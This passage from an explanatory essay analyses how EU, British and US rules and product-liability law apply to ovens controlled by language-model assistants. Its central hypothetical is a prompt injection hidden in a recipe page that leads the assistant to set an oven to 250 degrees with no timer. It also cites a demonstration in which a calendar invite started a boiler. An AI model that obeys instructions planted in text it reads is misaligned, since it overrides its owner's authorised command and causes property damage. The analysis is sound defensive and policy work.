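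In the United States, the standards institute NIST published a voluntary baseline for consumer devices, IR 8425, in 2022. It describes capabilities such as access control and secure updates. The table compares it with the European and British rules.

| Failure | Cyber Resilience Act, from December 2027 | British rules | NIST baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared default password | Secure default settings | Banned | Access control |
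| One customer can control other people's devices | Protection from unauthorised access | No specific rule | Access control |
| Device installs firmware from an unverified source | Protection of programs from unauthorised changes | No specific rule | Secure update mechanism |
| Manufacturer stops issuing updates | Support for at least five years in most cases | Published minimum period | Information about support |
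| Nobody handles reports of flaws | A contact point and a process for fixing flaws | A published contact point | A way to receive reports |
| Model misreads a permitted command | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |

NIST's baseline also requires a check that data passed between a product's parts has the expected format and content. Like the range checks described earlier, this could catch an impossible oven temperature but not an unwanted one.

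The US Cyber Trust Mark is meant to show shoppers which products meet requirements based on NIST's work. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set up the voluntary label in 2024, but lost the programme's lead administrator in December 2025. It named a replacement in April 2026 (FCC, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance*, 2026). In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year* that the commissioner now in charge hopes to see labelled products in shops within a year.

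The law firm Wiley's *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026) explains that the FCC still has to decide which security controls the label requires and how to test them. The label doesn't cover third-party components that the manufacturer doesn't control, which might include a language model provided by another company. According to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026), the agency has proposed that manufacturers renew their certification every three years, and is considering more frequent checks for baby monitors, security cameras and children's products. Three years is a long interval for an assistant, because its provider can replace the model overnight. The public can comment until 23 December.

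### An oven that obeys a recipe

Suppose a friend shares a link to a lasagne recipe, and the owner asks the assistant to set the oven for it. The oven runs genuine signed firmware, and the owner's account has a strong password. The recipe calls for 40 minutes at 180 degrees, but somebody has added text to the page that causes the model to set the oven to 250 degrees with no timer. The owner presses the remote-start button, puts the lasagne in and goes to the garden. The food burns, and smoke damages the kitchen.

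Nobody stole a password or changed the firmware, so the rules on passwords and updates didn't fail. The oven would comply with the British rules if its manufacturer had also published a contact point and a support period. In the United States, no mandatory federal cybersecurity standard applies to ovens, and a voluntary label wouldn't impose one.

The Cyber Resilience Act's requirement to protect commands fits this case better. The owner authorised 40 minutes at 180 degrees, and an outsider's text changed that. The manufacturer could reply that the owner told the assistant to follow the page, and that nobody altered the command after the model wrote it. The owner has the better argument, because asking for a recipe doesn't authorise whatever a stranger has hidden in it. But no court has decided the question, and the requirement doesn't apply to new ovens until December 2027.

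The Act also requires manufacturers to assess a product's cybersecurity risks and take the results into account in its design. In 2025, researchers showed publicly that a calendar invitation could start a boiler. A manufacturer that later let an assistant control an oven without considering malicious instructions in the text it reads would struggle to defend its risk assessment.

Product-safety rules cover the heat an oven produces, not what caused it to heat. A Wi-Fi oven must meet the Radio Equipment Directive's safety requirement, and manufacturers normally show compliance through standards such as the IEC 60335 series. Since 250 degrees is an ordinary setting, the oven could burn the food and still pass. The General Product Safety Regulation, in force since December 2024, is broader. Its criteria for a safe product include protection from outside interference that could affect safety,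 and they also mention functions that learn or evolve. For ovens, though, the regulation mainly fills gaps left by more specific laws, and it is open to argument whether hidden instructions fall into such a gap.

If nobody had planted anything and the model had misread the recipe, the case under the Cyber Resilience Act would be much weaker. The owner would have to rely mostly on product-safety and liability law, even though the dinner burned in both cases.

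### Who might have to pay

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, requires an injured person claiming against a manufacturer to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive explicitly counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said after 9 December, which the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) set out to correct. The correction was published in May 2026.

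Which law applies depends on when the manufacturer or importer first supplied that particular oven to the market, not on when the owner bought it. Two identical ovens sold on the same day in January 2027 could come under different laws if one had been in a retailer's warehouse since November. According to Product Law Perspective (2026), the older oven stays under the previous law unless a substantial modification or update brings it under the new one.

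Suppose the fire costs the owner €30 in food, €2,000 in kitchen repairs and €700 for a ruined oven. The owner could claim €2,030 under the new directive, which excludes damage to the defective product itself. The owner would have to claim for the oven on another basis, such as the sales contract. The previous directive had a €500 threshold for property damage, so an owner who lost only the food could not have claimed under it.

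The appliance maker is the most likely defendant. Under the EU directive, an oven is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking into account foreseeable use, cybersecurity requirements and the products likely to be used with it. The directive treats a "related service" as a component, and its recitals give a voice-assistant service for controlling products as an example. If the appliance maker authorised the connection, it can be liable for a defect in the assistant as well as in the oven. Making a connection technically possible doesn't by itself count as authorising it. An oven maker that advertises a particular assistant and builds the connection is therefore in a weaker position than one whose customer has connected OpenClaw through a home-made bridge.

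The maker can't reduce its liability by blaming whoever planted the text, because the directive doesn't allow a reduction when a third party's act and a defect together cause the damage. It also can't exclude liability in its terms of service. It can argue that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, but this would be difficult after the public demonstrations of 2025. Showing that nobody knows how to stop every prompt injection wouldn't be enough by itself, because a defect that could have been discovered falls outside this defence even if nobody could have fixed it.

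The assistant provider can be liable as the maker of a defective component if the appliance maker authorised the connection. The defect may be that the provider let a model that reads web pages access an oven without any check in between. The owner can pursue both companies for the full loss, and the one that pays can then seek a contribution from the other.

**The model developer** has a less direct connection to the accident, but a claim against it is possible because the directive's recitals treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The developer could argue that a general-purpose model isn't defective merely because deceptive input can cause it to fail, and that the assistant provider chose to connect it to an oven. The directive exempts a component's maker from liability if the maker proves that the defect is due to the design of the product containing the component. It also excludes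 free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

**The owner** may receive less compensation if their own fault contributed to the damage, for example by turning off a confirmation that would have shown "250 °C, no timer". Going into the garden while dinner cooks is ordinary behaviour and shouldn't reduce it much. An owner who built the connection from free software might have nobody to claim against. The friend who shared the recipe in good faith isn't a manufacturer, and the recitals exclude the content of digital files from the definition of a product. The person who planted the instruction could be liable under ordinary national law, but would be hard to find.

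Evidence may matter more than these arguments. The oven receives only the setting of 250 degrees, and the page it came from may have changed by the next day. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and must presume a defect if the company refuses. It must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the owner shows that a defect is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption. However, a maker that keeps no logs has none to disclose, which may make the owner's case harder.

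The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, which may be well after security support ends. A manufacturer may still be liable for an eight-year-old oven that is unsafe because it lacks an update the manufacturer was able to supply. Manufacturers could therefore have a financial reason to keep fixing dangerous faults after the five-year minimum for security support.

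In Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but it is uncertain whether the Act applies to software supplied separately. In the United States, liability depends largely on state law. According to *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*, the FCC declined to give makers of labelled products any protection from lawsuits.

### Old tests and new sentences

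Some would argue that product law doesn't need special provisions for language models. Its main tests are deliberately general. They concern the risks a manufacturer could foresee and the safety people can expect, and a court can apply them to a hidden instruction as easily as to a loose wire. A law about prompt injection might be out of date within a few years, while a general duty would also cover whatever attacks replace it. The Product Liability Directive supports this view because it covers software, connected services and products that acquire new features, and the lasagne example fits its terms fairly easily.

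This argument is weaker for checks made before a product goes on sale. A laboratory can test every button on an oven, but it can't test every sentence that might lead a model to operate it. If the laboratory tried 100 hostile recipes and none worked, the true success rate for recipes of that kind could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Attackers would also look for other kinds. The result would apply only to the model tested, which the provider might replace a month later without changing the oven.

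Lawsuits can't make up for weak testing, because few people would sue over a ruined €30 dinner. A fault that ruined one such dinner in each of 100,000 homes would cost households €3 million in total, but the manufacturer might never face a claim. Liability therefore gives manufacturers a much stronger reason to prevent house fires than to prevent small, frequent errors.

Regulators could avoid testing an endless range of user instructions by testing the oven as if the language model had failed. Safety laboratories already run tests with a thermostat disabled, and they could similarly replace the model with a program that sends the most dangerous sequence of commands the oven permits, including repeated starts and missing timers. The result would remain valid if the provider changed the model, as long as the oven's own limits stayed the same.

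Such a test would catch an oven that can run all night without a timer, but an oven that reaches 250 degrees would still pass, because people need that temperature for pizza. To protect the lasagne, a standard would also have to require software outside the model to record when the model has read outside text, and to show the owner the temperature and time before the oven starts.
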